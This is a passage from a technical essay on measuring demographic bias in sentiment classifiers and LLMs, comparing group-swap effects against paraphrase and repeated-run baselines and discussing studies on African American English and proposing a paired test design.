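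A tester who wants to find new failures might do better to write new sentences. If 4,448 new sentences failed at the same rate as the first 928, they would expose about 560 failures. This is only a rough estimate, because an LLM would probably start repeating itself. The topical step writes new sentences and would be the natural comparison, but the paper doesn't report how many failures it found.

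In one example, the original describes a man who "immersed himself in coding", wrote intricate algorithms and solved complex problems "with ease". The syntactic variant starts "Immersed in coding, he effortlessly created intricate algorithms". At least one classifier treated the male and female versions alike in the original wording but differently in the variant.

It is hard to see why the new wording would bring out a gender bias. The original mentions gender twice, with "he" and "himself" or "she" and "herself", and the variant only once. The variant also differs in vocabulary as well as structure, with "with ease" changed to "effortlessly" and "solving" to "tackled". The paper doesn't give the scores, so the gap may have grown a great deal or just enough to cross the threshold.

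In the original text of the second example, the person is "extremely competitive" and always tries to "one-up others". In the lexical variant, the person "wasn't competitive at all" and was happy to let others lead. Some classifiers passed the first case and failed the second.

This result is more interesting, but the variant describes a different kind of person instead of rewording the same description. People hold different stereotypes about unassertive men and unassertive women, and a classifier could have learned one and not the other. The example is therefore a good reason to test more traits and both positive and negative sentences, but it provides little evidence that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning reveals hidden bias.

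### Other explanations for the new failures

A failure that appears only after rewording still counts, because the classifier gave a man and a woman different results for the same description. This could affect anyone whom customers describe in those words. It is unclear whether the cause is a group effect that the original wording hid or general instability.

With a fixed threshold, a small change in the gap between scores can create a new failure. If the scores for two versions of the original differ by 0.19 and those for two versions of the variant differ by 0.21, the classifier passes the first case and fails the second. Other gaps will move from 0.21 to 0.19. The paper counts failures that appear after rewording but not failures that disappear, so readers can't tell whether rewording revealed more bias or just changed which cases failed.

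The number of attempts also matters, because each original has about four lexical variants and one syntactic variant, which give a classifier about five more chances to fail. More variants can only add to the count of new failures, just as searching more synonyms finds more words that flip a label. To show that diversity itself helps, the developers would have to compare equally large sets of varied and repetitive sentences.

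Some of the failures are differences in emotion rather than sentiment. Three of the 14 classifiers label emotions, and BTC-SAM counts any difference in label as a failure. One of them labelled both a middle-aged couple and a teenage couple at a concert "joy" in the original wording, but after rewording it labelled the middle-aged couple "admiration" and the teenage couple "joy". Both emotions are positive, so a sentiment classifier that made the same distinction internally would still give both couples the same label. All three of the paper's examples for lexical diversity come from this classifier, although the other two are more serious. In one, a man who detests the calm life of the city gets "neutral", while a woman who detests it gets "annoyance".

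Removing the three emotion classifiers lowers BTC-SAM's discovery rates for age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation by only 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points, so these classifiers account for little of the overall failure rate. They may account for more of the failures that appear only after rewording, but the paper doesn't report those failures by classifier.

Another problem is that the syntactic variants add context, which can change which emotion labels fit. In one original, a person feels proud to see their savings grow. The variant adds that this was "reaffirming the benefits of consistent saving habits and wise financial decisions", and an emotion classifier labels the woman's version "admiration" and the man's "pride". The added words praise good habits, which makes "admiration" more plausible for both. The new disagreement may have arisen because the sentence now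 fits the two labels about equally well, in which case almost any small change could change the label.

Some pairs also change more than the group. A case about a volunteer at a homeless shelter compares a Muslim man called Kiran with a Jewish man called David. Kiran is more often a Hindu or Sikh name, so a difference in score could come from the religion, the name or the odd combination of the two. The original and the variant use the same names, so the names don't explain why only the variant failed, but they make it hard to call the failure religious bias.

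BTC-SAM's many paraphrases don't provide a control for instability. The system compares the groups within each wording, and the paper doesn't report how much scores change when the wording changes and the group stays the same. Even if it did, these variants would make a poor baseline, because half of the lexical ones are meant to reverse the sentiment and the syntactic ones add about eight words, while a group swap may change only one. A fair control needs harmless changes of about the same size as the swap.

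Varied wording can be more useful for checking a bias that a tester has already found. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reworded test sentences to check whether a measure of bias inside LLMs, rather than in sentiment classifiers, detected bias equally well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for a Llama model was 0.892 with the original sentences, 0.898 with one set of synonyms, 0.912 with passive sentences, and 0.840 when the subjects became "the person" or "the people". A sentiment tester could likewise check whether a classifier that scores sentences about Muslims lower than those about Christians in one wording also does so in most others.

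## Separating group effects from general instability

BTC-SAM counts a failure whenever two groups' scores differ by more than 0.2, and a count like that can make the less biased of two classifiers look worse. Suppose a tester writes four paraphrases of a mildly favourable review, each with one version about a man and one about a woman, and subtracts the woman's positive score from the man's. Here are invented results for two classifiers:

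| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy classifier | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| Steady classifier | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The jumpy classifier fails all four cases and the steady one passes them all. But the jumpy classifier favours the man in two wordings and the woman in the other two, which suggests general instability. The steady classifier favours the man by about the same amount in all four, which suggests a group effect.

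A little algebra supports the first reading. Let $m_j$ and $w_j$ be the man's and the woman's scores in wording $j$, and $d_j = m_j - w_j$ the difference between them. Then

$$d_1 - d_2 = (m_1 - m_2) - (w_1 - w_2)$$

For the jumpy classifier, the left side is 0.49, so at least one of the two scores must have changed by 0.245 or more when only the wording changed. A group difference that keeps reversing between paraphrases therefore implies instability. The steady classifier may also be unstable, since rewording could move both scores up or down together without changing the difference.

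An average of zero doesn't rule out bias, though. Suppose the jumpy classifier's four numbers came from reviews of a mechanic, a childminder, a plumber and a nurse. They would still average zero, but a classifier that scores men higher in trades and women higher in caring jobs has probably learned a stereotype. To distinguish this from instability, the tester needs several paraphrases for each topic. If the man scores higher in nearly every wording about the mechanic, and the woman in nearly every wording about the childminder, the direction of the gap depends on the topic.

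### A harmless edit of the same size

The tester also needs a paraphrase baseline, which measures how far a harmless edit moves the score. Yang and colleagues found that medical answers flipped about as often after a paraphrase as after a gender swap. They use causal inference to argue for the baseline. In its terms, every swap is a "compound treatment" that changes both the gender and the wording. A tester can also write the change in many ways, such as replacing only the pronouns or stating the gender outright, and a model may react differently to each. "The effect of gender" is therefore not a single well-defined quantity, so they ask whether the swap changes the output more than a comparable change of wording does.

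They make the two edits comparable by matching the share of tokens each one changes. A program measures this share for the swap, then prompts GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase whose share is within half a percentage point of it. GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts. If none is close enough, the program normally uses the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the swap did. In a 58-token question about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

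Matching the size of the edits matters because larger paraphrases flip more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as they raised the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase from 5% to 60%. Comparing a one-word group swap with a full rewrite could therefore hide a classifier's bias, while comparing a long description of a person's background with a one-word paraphrase could make a fair classifier look biased.

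The next step is to measure the change in each text separately. Flip rate ignores any change that doesn't cross the threshold, so Yang and colleagues mainly rely on measures that use the probabilities. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 for completely different ones:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k P(k) \log_2 \frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k Q(k) \log_2 \frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

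Here $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each answer $k$ before and after the edit, and $M$ is their average. A fall in the positive probability from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of about 0.02 without flipping the predicted label, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label but gives a JSD of only 0.0003.

For each text $i$, they subtract the divergence that the paraphrase caused from the divergence that the swap caused:

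$$\Delta_i = \text{JSD}(\text{original}_i, \text{swapped}_i) - \text{JSD}(\text{original}_i, \text{paraphrased}_i)$$

A paired t-test then checks whether the average $\Delta_i$ is above zero. Pairing helps because some texts are sensitive to almost any edit. Such a text will probably have a large divergence on both sides, and the subtraction removes much of it.

### 120 tests on medical triage

Yang and colleagues used this method to recheck an earlier study, which had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence LLMs' medical advice more than they influence experts' advice. The data were 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes/no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as lab tests. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the language uncertain ("maybe", "I think") or made it colourful ("really",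 exclamation marks). With two models (the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken) and five measures of change, this made

$$4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 120$$

tests. Only five found a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase, after a correction for the number of tests. All five were for colourful language on the smaller model, and none was for gender.

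The choice of baseline greatly affected the results for style. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, adding "A family member came with me to the appointment." before the original text. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped the 70B model's answers 10 percentage points more often than this sentence did, but only 2 points more often than the matched paraphrase. The colourful versions typically changed about half as many tokens as the original contained, so a single added sentence was too small an edit for a fair comparison.

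The matching worked much better for small edits. Of the 200 paraphrases made to match a gender edit, 98% were within the tolerance. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases were within it, and the rest all changed the text too little. The five significant results for colourful language may therefore be slightly inflated, but poor matching can't explain the lack of significant results for gender.

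A test that finds so little could be insensitive, so Yang and colleagues added two controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The 8B model's answer flipped in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than under the paraphrase baseline, and the 70B model's answer flipped in 96%. For the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. Four of the five measures showed no significant effect on the 8B model, and the fifth was only just significant (p = 0.046).

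The positive control shows only that the method can detect an enormous effect. To test smaller ones, Yang and colleagues simulated effects of known size. JSD detected moderate effects reliably, while flip rate often did little better than chance. Flip rate is least useful when nearly every answer is the same, as with the 8B model, which classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing resources. A sentiment test of strongly positive reviews would have the same weakness, because a small group effect would rarely change a label.

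### A gender effect that barely changes labels

The same method did find a gender effect in another task. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies, split equally between professors and nurses and between men and women, and asked which profession each person had. They recorded the log-odds of "professor", $\log(p / (1 - p))$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance.

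This time they measured direction as well as size. They coded a swap as $d_i = +1$ if it made the person a woman and $d_i = -1$ if it made the person a man. With that coding, their regression comes down to an average:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \left( y_i^{\text{swapped}} - y_i^{\text{paraphrased}} \right)$$

where $y_i$ is the log-odds for biography $i$. If the swaps moved outputs up and down at random, the terms would cancel and $\hat{\beta}$ would be close to zero. It was −0.49 for the 32B model and −0.52 for the 8B model, and chance can't plausibly explain either. Making the person a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit.

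A shift of half a unit in log-odds would lower a 50% probability to 38%, but few biographies were near 50%. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 15 the model's probability is above 99.9999% with or without the shift. On the 32B model, the gender swap therefore flipped only 0.7 percentage points more labels than the paraphrase did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the extra flips on the 8B model were no longer significant, while the regression still detected the effect easily. This is the pattern of the steady classifier, and a tester who looked only at labels would probably have missed it.

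Such an effect makes little difference to a company that only counts labels, but it could distort a ranking of employees by average score.

Yang and colleagues ran no directional test in another of their experiments, so its result remains open. They reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios that ask for a yes-or-no decision about a described person, and compared 14 other descriptions with a white 60-year-old man. Describing the person as Black moved the 70B model towards "yes" by 1.00 log-odds on average, twice the gender effect in the biographies. But none of the 14 descriptions had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, and the researchers conclude that the demographic signal is indistinguishable from the response to paraphrasing.

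That conclusion is too strong, because these tests compared only the size of the changes. Suppose paraphrases move the log-odds by about 1 in either direction, while "Black" nearly always moves them up by about 1. The sizes match, but the second pattern is a clear group effect. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because it suits swaps between two opposites better than comparisons with one reference person. They could still have compared the average signed change for each description with that for its paraphrases.

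None of these tasks is sentiment analysis, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for sentiment classifiers. The method is easy to apply to them because it needs only probabilities and a way to write paraphrases, but the results may differ. If sentiment classifiers are steadier, a group effect of the same size would be easier to detect because the baseline variation would be lower.

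### Why repeated runs are not enough

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used a different baseline in their study of 18 LLMs that grade call-centre staff. They gave each model the same transcript several times, with the same prompt and settings, and measured how much its judgements varied. Claude Sonnet 4 had a flip rate of 1.33% for repeated runs and 5.41% when they changed details that should be irrelevant. They conclude that the models respond systematically to these changes and that the effects are fairness violations.

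The comparison supports the first half of that conclusion, that Sonnet 4 reacted to the changes, because chance variation can't account for most of the flips. But repeated runs contain no rewording, so they can't show whether the model reacted to the group or to the new words. The 5.41% is also an average over all 13 types of change in the study, including notes about past performance and the tone of the agent's speech, so it isn't a flip rate for identity swaps.

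The problem is clearest for a model that always gives the same output for the same text. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a baseline of 0.00% and a flip rate of 10.57%, which Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe as predictable but skewed behaviour. But such a model can still be very sensitive to wording. Most fine-tuned sentiment classifiers are also perfectly repeatable, so with this baseline a single flip would count as bias. DeepSeek R1, by contrast, had a flip rate of 10.88% and a baseline of 9.00%, so chance may explain most of its flips.

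Their own data include something closer to a rewording control. Some of the 13 changes altered only the agent's style, and these are the average flip rates over all 18 models:

| Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Ethnicity (name only) | 6.02% |
| Religion (name only) | 6.25% |
| Gender (name and pronouns) | 6.78% |
| Politeness | 6.93% |
| Formality | 7.07% |
| Directness | 7.63% |

Swapping identities flipped slightly fewer judgements than changing style did. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take the style figures as a sign of robustness, and by that standard the identity figures are hardly evidence of bias. The comparison is rough, because changing an agent's style probably alters more words than changing a name.

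Flip rates rose to 9.71% for ethnicity and 9.24% for religion when the agent also used phrases such as "Gracias" or "Inshallah". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues attribute this to implicit bias, which is plausible, but the added phrases also make the edit larger. Inserting neutral phrases such as "All the best" at the same points would help separate the two explanations.

Tests of a prompted sentiment classifier need both a repeated-sampling baseline and a paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice between the two can matter. They sampled each answer ten times and tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop.

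### Instability can have a direction

So far, a consistent direction has counted as evidence of a group effect, but random disturbance can also push a model's outputs mostly one way. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, which tested LLMs that judge whether a text shows social bias. Each judge read a question that could invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and an answer written by Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the judges. The judge then decided whether the answer supported the first person, the second person or neither. Ryu and colleagues introduced typing errors or informal spelling into 3,822 such answers, or removed punctuation from them, and checked whether the verdicts changed.

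When they put typing errors in about 30% of the words, these verdicts changed:

| Judge | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama changed about 11% of its "neither" verdicts to a person but only about 0.1% of the verdicts that picked a person to "neither", so the imbalance isn't due to having more neutral verdicts to change. GPT-5.4's changes were close to even in both directions. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole answer to reach a neutral verdict, whereas one surviving fragment can be enough to pick a person. They didn't test this explanation.

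The word "bias" in the title needs care because Ryu and colleagues counted any move from "neither" to a named person as fabricated bias, without checking whether the person matched the stereotype. No human checked that the damaged answers kept their meaning, either. The study does show that meaningless damage can make a judge report more bias than in the clean text, and that the changes can be very one-sided.

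A sentiment classifier might tend to give awkward wording a lower positive score. Suppose a tester collects real reviews that mention Christians and changes "Christian" to "Muslim". If the edit often leaves the text slightly unnatural, the scores could fall even if the classifier treats both groups alike.

Swapping in both directions solves this. Let $g$ be the effect of changing "Christian" to "Muslim", and $c$ the effect of disturbing the text, whichever group it names. The average changes are then

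$$\text{Christian to Muslim} = g + c \qquad \text{Muslim to Christian} = -g + c$$

Half the difference between the two changes is $g$, and half their sum is $c$. If the first change is −0.05 and the second is +0.01, then $g$ is −0.03 and $c$ is −0.02. A tester who swapped only from "Christian" to "Muslim" would have reported a group effect of −0.05. Yang and colleagues' coding of $+1$ and $-1$ also isolates the group effect, because an effect that is the same in both directions cancels out.

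### Imperfect paraphrases and null results

Paraphrases are rarely perfect. If some of them change the meaning, the model's output can reasonably change too, and the paraphrase baseline comes out too high. Yang and colleagues accept this and argue that it makes their test conservative, since a real group effect then has to exceed a higher baseline.

The bar can rise a lot in sentiment analysis, where near-synonyms differ in strength. Suppose that a truly harmless rewording flips 3% of labels. If 10% of the paraphrases change the sentiment, and the classifier correctly changes its label on 60% of those, the baseline becomes

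$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 8.7\%$$

A group swap with an 8% flip rate would then look harmless, although it flips more than twice as many labels as a good paraphrase.

The test is conservative only for someone trying to prove bias. Careless paraphrases raise the baseline, which helps a company that wants to show its classifier is fair. Reviewers should check the paraphrases as strictly as the group swaps, preferably without knowing which result would suit the company.

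A null result is weak evidence of fairness. The 14.9% and 14.1% flip rates on medical exam questions differ by 0.8 percentage points, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 points. Gender could therefore still be changing up to three answers in every hundred beyond the effect of rewording. Yang and colleagues also ran this experiment on a steadier 70B model, where the gender swap flipped 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038).

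Null results are even weaker evidence when the sample is small. In an experiment on pain treatment with only 50 patient descriptions, changing the patient from white to Black moved the 8B Qwen3 model towards treatment by an estimated 0.54 log-odds, relative to adding a fixed sentence. This is about as large as the gender effect in the biographies, but with so few descriptions it could be due to chance.

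To argue that a classifier is fair, a tester should state in advance the largest acceptable group difference, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Even then, the result covers only the output the tester measured. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that output probabilities can't fully show whether an LLM is fair, because bias can also appear in its tone. This matters for a prompted classifier that explains its labels to staff or customers.

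### A test design for sentiment

To combine these ideas, a tester could start with 300 short reviews in which the person's group shouldn't affect the sentiment. The reviews would cover about six topics and be balanced between praise and complaints. The tester would write four paraphrases of each one, and people who can't see the classifier's output would then check that all four express the same sentiment about equally strongly.

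Each paraphrase needs three versions. Two name different groups, such as "The Christian plumber was slow but did a decent job" and "The Muslim plumber was slow but did a decent job". The third makes a harmless edit of the same size to one of these, such as changing "but" to "yet". This edit should be made to the Christian version half the time and to the Muslim version the other half. This makes 12 texts per review and 3,600 in total, which a fine-tuned classifier can score quickly. With a prompted LLM, the tester should run each text several times and average the scores.

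For review $i$ and paraphrase $j$, let $d_{ij}$ be the Christian version's score minus the Muslim version's, and let $b_{ij}$ be the change caused by the harmless edit. The tester first averages over the four paraphrases of each review:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{j=1}^{4} d_{ij} \qquad E_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{j=1}^{4} \left( |d_{ij}| - |b_{ij}| \right)$$

$D_i$ measures the direction of the group difference, and $E_i$ measures how much the group swap's effect exceeds the harmless edit's. The final results are the averages of $D_i$ and $E_i$ over the 300 reviews.

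Averaging within each review first is important because paraphrases of one review are related observations. If a classifier favours the Christian plumber in one wording, it will probably do so in the others too, so four paraphrases provide less evidence than four separate reviews. With $n$ reviews, $m$ paraphrases of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between the differences for the same review, the equivalent number of independent observations is about

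$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6, the 1,200 pairs give about as much information as 429 independent pairs. Treating all 1,200 as independent in a t-test would make the standard error about 40% too small.

The standard error should therefore come from the spread of the 300 values of $D_i$. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the standard error is $0.10 / \sqrt{300} \approx 0.006$, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.011 either side of the average. That is precise enough to check a limit of 0.02. For flip rates, the tester can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws reviews at random with replacement, keeping all 12 texts of each review together, and recalculates the result each time.

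Ryu and colleagues took a similar precaution with their 3,822 answers, which came from only 42 questions filled with different pairs of names. They counted the changed verdicts for each question before testing. With all three kinds of noise combined, Llama switched away from "neither" more often than towards it on 41 of the 42 questions, so a few odd questions could not have produced the imbalance.

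Here is how a tester might read four invented sets of results:

| Average of $D_i$ | Average size of group difference | Average size of harmless change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | A consistent group effect |
| 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.22 | General instability |
| 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.02 | A group effect that may reverse between topics |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 | A group effect hidden among larger random changes |

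In the third case, the tester should choose topics before the test, average $D_i$ separately for each one, and correct for testing several. A comparison of sizes alone would miss the fourth case, provided the confidence interval for $D_i$ excludes zero.

The design also needs controls. Changing "decent" to "terrible" should shift the score much more than the harmless edit does, and changing the day of the plumber's visit should not. The average signed value of $b_{ij}$ is also worth reporting, because a value far from zero would mean that harmless edits push the scores in one direction.

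If the test uses names to signal groups, as the Equity Evaluation Corpus does, sentences that share a name are also related observations. The tester should use many names for each group and check that the result doesn't depend on one or two of them.

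## When instability affects some groups more than others

If rewording changes a classifier's labels more often for one group than for another, the instability is itself unfair, even when both groups get the same average score. The test design above treats general instability only as a nuisance to subtract from a group comparison.

### Equal average scores, unequal flip rates

Suppose that reviews of Christian and Muslim plumbers both have an average positive score of 0.50, but rewording flips 4% of the labels for Christian plumbers and 12% for Muslim ones. These invented numbers show two ways this could happen:

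| | Christian | Muslim, larger movements | Muslim, scores nearer the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, favourable reviews | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.635 |
| Average score, unfavourable reviews | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.365 |
| Average score, all reviews | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation after rewording | 0.115 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| Labels flipped | 4% | 12% | 12% |

The flip rates assume a threshold of 0.5 and scores that follow a bell curve around each average.

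In the last column, the word "Muslim" lowers the scores for praise and raises those for complaints. This is a group effect, but averaging $D_i$ over a balanced set of reviews would hide it, because the decreases and increases cancel out.

*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) describes a related problem called "robustness bias", in which one group lies significantly closer to or farther from a classifier's decision boundary than the others. Its example is a model that predicts age from photographs. A disturbance of a given size causes errors on some Black and female faces but not on white and male ones.

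The disadvantage to Muslim plumbers can be much larger than eight percentage points. Suppose a website flags any plumber with fewer than 90% positive labels, and that each plumber has 20 reviews, all favourable. Three wrong labels are enough to get a plumber flagged. If errors are independent, that happens to about 4% of the Christian plumbers and 44% of the Muslim ones. The classifier also mistakes more complaints about Muslim plumbers for praise, which keeps the group averages equal but doesn't help a good plumber who has no complaints.

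The 300 reviews in the earlier design are enough to test for such a gap. Each review has four paraphrases, which form six pairs. For each group's version of review $i$, let $u_i$ be the share of those pairs whose two labels differ. The gap is the average of

$$G_i = u_i^{\text{Muslim}} - u_i^{\text{Christian}}$$

and the tester can get a confidence interval by resampling whole reviews. Both groups' versions use the same paraphrases, so a bad paraphrase should affect both about equally.

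A simpler test that rewords each text once, using separate reviews for each group, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{n} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for the eight-point gap runs from about 4 to 12 points with $n = 300$ reviews per group, and from about 1 to 15 points with 100. When each group has separate reviews, one group's may also express milder opinions, for which the classifier's labels are easier to flip.

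### Paraphrases in the style of a group

The writer of a text can belong to a group too. Rewriting a review in a dialect, or in a style that people associate with women or teenagers, tests stability and fairness at once. The contact-centre study did this on a small scale with phrases such as "Inshallah".

*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) tests the effect of paraphrasing on a task other than sentiment, using 1,954 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Llama 2 13B paraphrased the descriptions of those situations in six styles: male, female, gender-ambiguous, young, middle-aged and old. The prompt named the group but didn't specify how its members write.

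To check the styles, they used LexHub, a tool that estimates a writer's age and gender from word choice. In a test on a tenth of the descriptions, the "female" paraphrase scored as more female than the "male" one in 72% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. With a prompt that described supposed male and female traits, the figure was 64%. The 72% is probably slightly too high, because they also used this measure to choose the model's settings.

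They then tested two LLMs without worked examples, and two encoders fine-tuned on the task. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Style | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.88 | 66.37 | 56.03 | 65.76 |
| Male | 57.58 | 64.27 | 55.24 | 63.40 |
| Female | 56.80 | 63.76 | 55.37 | 63.56 |
| Ambiguous | 56.19 | 64.38 | 54.75 | 62.48 |
| Young | 54.63 | 63.97 | 54.04 | 63.05 |
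| Middle-aged | 57.72 | 65.50 | 55.01 | 63.61 |
| Old | 56.75 | 65.45 | 55.11 | 63.30 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that demographic paraphrasing significantly affects performance. Every style lowered accuracy, but the differences between groups were small. Accuracy on the male and female styles differed by less than one point for all four models, and the encoders did slightly better on the female style. All four models did worse on the "young" style than on the "old" one, by 0.25 to 2.12 points. With 1,954 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, although comparing answers to the same questions across styles would be more precise.

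The experiment also has no baseline of paraphrases written without a group in the prompt, so the models' difficulties may come from Llama 2's rewording in general rather than from the styles.

Some of the paraphrases are caricatures. "Totally" appears 753 times in the "young" set, more than once for every three descriptions, and one character goes to Mexico for "chillaxation". The "male" set is full of "buddies". When Arora and colleagues inspected questions that a model got wrong only in the female style, 36% of the paraphrases were invalid, mostly because Llama 2 had added details, often niceness or politeness. For the male style, 13% were invalid. Judging by the percentages, the samples were probably only 28 and 23 questions, so the difference could be chance.

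In a sentiment test, added niceness could justify a higher positive score for the "female" version.

### Sentiment labels on African American English

Using text that people actually wrote avoids caricaturing how a group speaks. For sentiment, the best source is tweets in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. AAE uses negative concord, in which two negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". A classifier that treats the two words as cancelling out would misread the sentence.

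Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025), in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o mini translate 5,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) into Standard American English and then back into AAE. Four LLMs labelled the sentiment of each version. Depending on the model, 21% to 28% of the tweets got a different label after translation into standard English, and 29% to 34% didn't get the same label for all three versions (the paper's text says up to 44%, which doesn't match its table).

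They also report that the models, especially Llama 3.1 8B, tend to label AAE as negative, but their evidence for this is confused. They compare the number of negative labels Llama gave with the numbers from other models, when they should compare it with Llama's own labels for the standard versions. Their counts also conflict. They say Llama labelled 1,160 of the original tweets positive, but then describe what happened to at least 1,469 such tweets. These problems affect the evidence for the direction of the bias, but not the disagreement rates.

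A larger study, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), repeated the design with 17,479 tweets and six open models. Gemini 3 Flash did the translation, and three native speakers of African American English (AAE) checked 2,000 of the examples. Labels differed between the AAE and standard versions for 15% to 53% of tweets, depending on the model.

To separate the effect of dialect from that of translation errors, the study also calculates agreement on only those tweets where the model gives the original and the back-translation the same label and native speakers found the back-translation natural. Labels for the standard version still differed in 13% to 48% of these cases, and the study attributes most of this to dialect.

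That doesn't follow for an unstable model. If a model picked one of three labels at random, two thirds of the tweets in the restricted set would still disagree, with no dialect bias at all. A better check is how often the label changes between the two AAE versions, which is a kind of paraphrase baseline. The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how often those labels agree:

$$P(\text{same label for both AAE versions}) \approx \frac{P(\text{same label for all three versions})}{\text{agreement on the restricted set}}$$

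For Gemma 3 this is 0.844 / 0.866, or 97.5%, so about 3% of labels change. The same calculation for every model gives:

| Model | AAE to standard English | AAE to back-translated AAE (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 20% | 8% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 22% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 47% |

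The two models that look most biased by the study's measure are mostly unstable. For the other four, changing a text's dialect flips far more labels than rewording it within the same dialect, which looks much more like a group effect. These estimates could be off by several points because the restricted set is small. The back-translations may also be closer to the originals than the standard versions are, which would make the baseline too low.

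The study also ran a dedicated sentiment classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, to check that translation had preserved the sentiment. The results can equally be read as a test of the classifier. It gave the AAE and standard English versions different labels for 18.6% of the tweets. About twice as many tweets got a more positive label in standard English as got a more negative one (2,154 against 1,091). The classifier labelled 19.4% of the AAE versions positive, compared with 25.4% of the standard English versions.

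The translation may cause some of that shift. In one example from Hassan and colleagues, "don't be such a bitch" became "don't be so difficult", which is milder. *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020) used human translators for accuracy, but people can soften a text too. The tester needs AAE speakers to label the two versions separately.

Paired versions also can't show which label is wrong. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, though for emotions rather than sentiment. They collected human labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, using only African American annotators fluent in the dialect for tweets with many of its features. SpanEmo, a popular BERT-based model, wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets with few or no dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini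 wrongly found anger 2.8 times as often in the dialect tweets and missed joy four times as often.

SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the study counted an emotion as present at scores as low as 0.05, but it used the same cut-off for both sets. The two sets contain different tweets, so differences in content may explain some of the gap. The choice of annotators probably doesn't explain the false positives for anger, because the African American annotators generally reported more anger than the others, which should have reduced them.

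Dorn and colleagues also found that the models' labels depended more on profanity than those annotators' labels did. This may explain why translation changes so many sentiment labels. If a classifier treats swearing as hostile when the writer is joking or being emphatic, removing the swearing will make the label more positive.

Translating in the other direction, from standard English into a dialect, is easier because standard text is plentiful. But the result may exaggerate the dialect or contain too little of it. The 2026 AAE study cites evidence that synthetic AAE understates the effects of real AAE. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used model-written Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, and acknowledges that the dialect features in this text reflect what a model has learned about these varieties. Two native Nigerian English speakers checked the generated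 sentences.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes a more thorough check, in which a native speaker reviewed all 546 model-translated prompt components for meaning, naturalness and added stereotypes. Such a review can remove caricatures, but it can't show that real speakers would have chosen those words.

### Training against word substitution

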